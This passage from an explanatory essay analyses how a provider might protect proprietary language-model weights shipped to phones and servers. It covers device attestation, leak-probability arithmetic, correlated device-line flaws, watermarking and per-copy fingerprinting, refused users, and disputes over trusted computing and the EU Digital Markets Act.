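Existing systems use intervals on a similar scale. Apple allows one fresh attestation per managed device every seven days. It considers new evidence unnecessary unless the device's properties change, though an occasional random request may catch a device that misreports them. BlackBerry's *Configure attestation for iOS devices* gives nine days as the shortest interval between challenges, followed by a grace period after which a device that has not responded counts as non-compliant. Firebase App Check, a Google service that protects servers from unauthorised apps, issues tokens that can last from 30 minutes to seven days.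 The default is one hour, according to Google's *REST Resource*. An app that calls a server is already online, so a short-lived token causes its user little inconvenience.

### Weights are not like bank accounts

A bank can tolerate some fraud because each break-in exposes one customer. If each of *N* phones fails independently with probability *p*, and each failure costs the bank an amount *A*, the expected loss is *NpA*. Reducing *p* to a tenth reduces the expected loss to a tenth.

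The provider's phones all hold the same file, so the first leak costs it the full value of keeping the weights secret, *V*, and later leaks cost little more. The expected loss is therefore

*V* · [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*],

where the part in brackets is the chance that at least one phone leaks. For a million phones, the two cases compare like this:

| Chance that one phone fails, *p* | Bank accounts lost on average | Chance that the model leaks |
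|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

A failure rate of one in a million would be excellent for a bank, but a model provider with that rate would probably lose its model. Keeping the risk of a leak under 1% requires a rate of about one in 100 million. Nobody could confirm that rate from experience, because supporting it at 95% confidence would take at least 300 million phones without a single leak.

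Stricter admission justifies turning more phones away only if it singles out the dangerous ones, and even then the remaining risk of a leak is large. Suppose *p* is one in a million and the provider starts to require Play Integrity's strong verdict, which turns away 145,000 phones. If those phones are no riskier than the others, the chance of a leak falls only from 63% to 57%. If they are ten times as risky, it falls from 90% to 57%.

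#### When one flaw opens a whole device line

The formula assumes that phones fail separately, but phones of the same model share a processor, firmware and a hypervisor. One flaw can open all of them. Suppose the million phones belong to 20 device lines of 50,000 each, and each line has a 1% chance of such a flaw while the weights are still valuable. If somebody always exploits the flaw, the chance of a leak is

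1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Selling another 50,000 phones of an existing line would not change this figure, but adding a new line would. To keep the risk under 1%, each line's chance of a flaw would have to be below about one in 2,000.

The provider should therefore focus more on device lines than on individual phones. If 19 lines each have a 0.5% chance of a flaw and one badly maintained line has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one line is flawed is 27%. Refusing the badly maintained line reduces it to 9% and affects 50,000 users, about a third as many as the strong verdict would. The lines may also share a weakness. If all 20 used the same hypervisor, and it had a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw, admitting any of them would carry at least a 5% risk.

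These probabilities are invented, and a provider would struggle to estimate the real ones. Still, they suggest planning for a leak as a normal event in the model's lifetime.

### Limiting what a leak costs

The provider can reduce *V* instead of *p* by shipping a smaller model. A model with 1 billion weights takes up about 1 GB at 8 bits per weight, runs on many more phones and is less valuable to a competitor, but it gives worse answers.

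Another option is to keep the last few layers of the model on a server, so a thief who copied the phone's part would have an incomplete model. But the phone would need the server for every token. With a 50-millisecond round trip, a 300-token answer would take 15 seconds longer. The phone would also send intermediate values that may reveal the user's text, and a thief might train replacements for the missing layers. It is simpler to run a complete small model on the phone and, with the user's consent, send hard questions to a larger one on the server.

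When a model runs on a server, the provider can refuse the next request from a phone it no longer trusts. Google already uses attestation this way. Apps that call its Gemini models through Firebase AI Logic can use App Check to attach proof that a request comes from the genuine app or an untampered device, and Google also offers tokens that work only once. Google began enforcing App Check for this service in all projects on 2 November 2026.

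Marking the weights can help the provider prove theft, but it does not prevent it. *THEMIS*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), adds a watermark to models inside finished Android apps. The owner can then test a suspect model without seeing its weights, by sending it special inputs and checking for the expected answers. The tool succeeded on 327 of 403 real apps. Its main tests used small image-recognition models, so the results may not carry over to a language model with 8 billion weights. The watermark is also technically a backdoor, though its purpose is harmless. A scanner for hidden behaviour might flag it, and a user who runs such scans could reasonably object to it.

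To find out which phone leaked the model, the provider must mark each copy differently. It can do this without storing a million files by dividing the model into 20 parts and making two slightly different versions of each, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. Download servers then store 16 GB in total, and each phone gets the 20 keys for its own combination, which take up 640 bytes. However, two thieves who compared their copies could mix the parts, and because almost every combination is in use, the mixed copy would usually point to an innocent user. Using 60 parts would make a false match very unlikely. The provider would also have to publish the hashes of both versions of every part so that users could still check their model against a public record.

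Identifying the phone is most useful when the provider has a contract with its owner. It is less of a deterrent to someone who bought a second-hand phone for cash.

Publishing the weights reduces the loss from theft to zero, but the provider gives up its exclusive use of the model.

### Honest users whom the policy refuses

Old phones whose makers have stopped issuing patches make up the largest group. For the 8 GB model, the 14.5% figure probably overstates the problem, because it averages over phones with Android 13 or later, and most of the older ones lack the memory for the model. Even Google's much smaller Gemini Nano is unavailable on many phones before any security check. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, its text features work on Pixel phones from the Pixel 9 onwards and on Samsung's Galaxy S series from the S25.

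Users of alternative operating systems may have better security than average. Play Integrity's device verdict covers only certified devices, which Android Developers defines as those that have passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follow Android's security model and shipped with Google's anti-malware features. The verdict sets no limit on the age of security patches, so a certified phone last patched three years ago can pass while a fully patched phone running GrapheneOS fails.

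The provider can fix this by accepting GrapheneOS's boot keys. The hypervisor is part of the operating system's kernel, so the provider would also have to trust GrapheneOS to build it properly. GrapheneOS suggests that services worried about cheap phones with faulty hardware attestation could run both checks and accept a pass from either one. That is reasonable for a shop or a news app, but if the provider used it to protect the weights, an attacker could choose the weaker check.

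Some phones have no Google services. MacDonald and Herwig note that Huawei, Samsung and Xiaomi have their own attestation systems, which the provider would have to support separately.

Repairs and resales cause less obvious failures. If a repair shop replaces the main circuit board, the phone has new keys, and the server no longer recognises a long-standing customer. The provider should let that customer enrol again after logging in. Google's device recall feature lets an app store three yes-or-no values about a device, which survive a factory reset, so the buyer of a second-hand phone may inherit a flag set because of the previous owner's behaviour. Google also records when the app last changed each value, so the provider can let old flags expire.

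According to Google, its newer prompts can guide users through some repairs inside the app, such as updating Google Play services or closing risky apps. They can't help when the phone's maker hasn't released the necessary patch. The provider therefore needs a message that explains the problem and a support team that can override a refusal. "Your phone last received a driver update 13 months ago" is more useful than "device not supported", and it gives an attacker little information that isn't already in the phone's settings.

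### Attestation and control over the owner's phone

Even an accurate check can be objectionable. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that "trusted computing" should be called "treacherous computing". The computer contains keys that its owner cannot read, and other people can use them to decide which programs the owner may run. On an ordinary computer, the owner can change a program and have it answer a server however they like. Providers want remote attestation because it takes that ability away.

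GrapheneOS makes a narrower argument, since it supports attestation and uses it in its own app. In May 2026 it accused Google and Apple of using Play Integrity and App Attest to lock out competing hardware and operating systems. Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems* adds that banks and governments increasingly require such checks for payments and digital identity. In November, GrapheneOS went further, saying that Google was pressuring phone makers not to work with it. It planned to take the matter to the US Department of Justice, according to Cybernews' *Google is waging war against us, GrapheneOS says, mentions prison time*. These are accusations by an interested party, and no court has ruled on them, but the effect on users is easier to confirm. It's FOSS's *GrapheneOS Accuses Google of Kneecapping Android Partners With Pixel Exclusives*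 notes that some banking apps turn away devices without Google's certification.

In Europe, the dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the power of the largest technology platforms. FSFE's *DMA* (2026) describes a July 2025 complaint to the European Commission, in which the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) and other groups said that Android users could not properly uninstall some apps. In 2026, the FSFE asked the Commission to extend the right to uninstall to AI models, so that users can delete them, recover the storage and rely on companies not to reinstall them without consent. If the same rule covered browsers, it would directly address Hanff's complaint about Chrome's model.

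On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to competing AI services. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, by 1 August 2027 other companies must be able to run their own models on the phone with the same hardware access as Google's models. This would benefit the provider in the running example. For some sensitive features, such as letting an assistant operate other apps, Google may still set objective security conditions, which independent bodies can also certify. A legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer argues that this allows Google some discretion that the Commission had denied Apple in an earlier decision.

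The order governs what Google must offer developers. It does not stop a developer from refusing phones that fail Play Integrity, so it leaves GrapheneOS's main complaint unresolved. When a user wrote to the Commission about this, its team promised to take the information into account, according to the forum post *I complained to the European Comission Digital Markets Act Team*.

Platform makers reply that somebody has to keep dangerous software away from people who can't judge it. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, defend the company's position in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They argue that outside companies lack Google's incentive to protect the whole device, that scammers will talk users into approving dangerous access, and that hidden instructions in a web page can hijack an AI agent. They accept independent testing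 but want Google and phone makers to keep the final say over approving and removing agents. Twelve security specialists signed the post, several of them from companies that test or certify products.

The danger is real, but it doesn't justify giving Google the final say, because Google sells an assistant that competes with the ones it would judge. The post also concerns software that requests deep access to a phone, and it doesn't explain why an app should refuse a well-maintained operating system that requests none.

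Model providers have a simpler defence. They can argue that nobody has a right to a company's secret weights, and that a user who dislikes the conditions can choose another assistant. This is persuasive as long as there are good alternatives, including models with open weights, but it would be much weaker for an assistant that people needed to reach a bank or a public service. Stallman's objection would also remain, since even a fair list of approved systems makes owners get someone's permission to change their own phones.

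A European project called UnifiedAttestation is building an open-source replacement for Google's checks. According to Android Authority, the phone maker Volla backs it, and its partners include the makers of two alternative Android systems. Publishing the code would let outsiders see how the checks work, but someone would still have to decide which systems pass. A provider can avoid much of the dispute by publishing its admission rules, accepting any operating system that meets them, and offering refused users the smaller model.

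### Three deployments

The admission policy depends on how many copies there are and who holds them. Suppose a company installs a much more valuable model on 100 servers that belong to its customers. Keeping the chance of a leak under 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 10,000 per server, which is 10,000 times higher than the rate allowed for a million phones. But the attackers may be professionals with months of physical access, so the servers need encrypted memory and protected accelerators. The company also knows each customer's name and can make each copy unique.

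| | Open-weight model | Proprietary 8 GB phone model | High-value model on a customer's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Altered files and hostile code | Theft by one owner; altered models on infected phones | Theft by an insider or an intruder at the customer's site |
| Required before release | Nothing from the device; the user checks the signature and hash | Verified or listed operating system, recent patches, attested protected environment | Named customer under contract, approved software, attested processor and accelerator with encrypted memory |
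| Lowers privileges only | Nothing | Malware warnings and risky apps | Unexpected changes in configuration, until an engineer has spoken to the customer |
| Checks after release | Hash at each load; malware scan at each update | Daily when online, with a seven-day lease | At each start and every hour, with a one-day lease |
| Offline use | Unlimited | Seven days, then the smaller model | One day, or longer by contract for isolated networks |
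| After a failed check | The user downloads the file again | Retry, smaller model, then human support | Stop renewing the key and investigate with the customer |
| If the weights leak | No loss | Assume that the secret is gone, and fix the flaw before the next version | Trace the marked copy and enforce the contract |
| Suitable when | The provider earns its money elsewhere | The provider could survive a leak | The customers are few and accountable |
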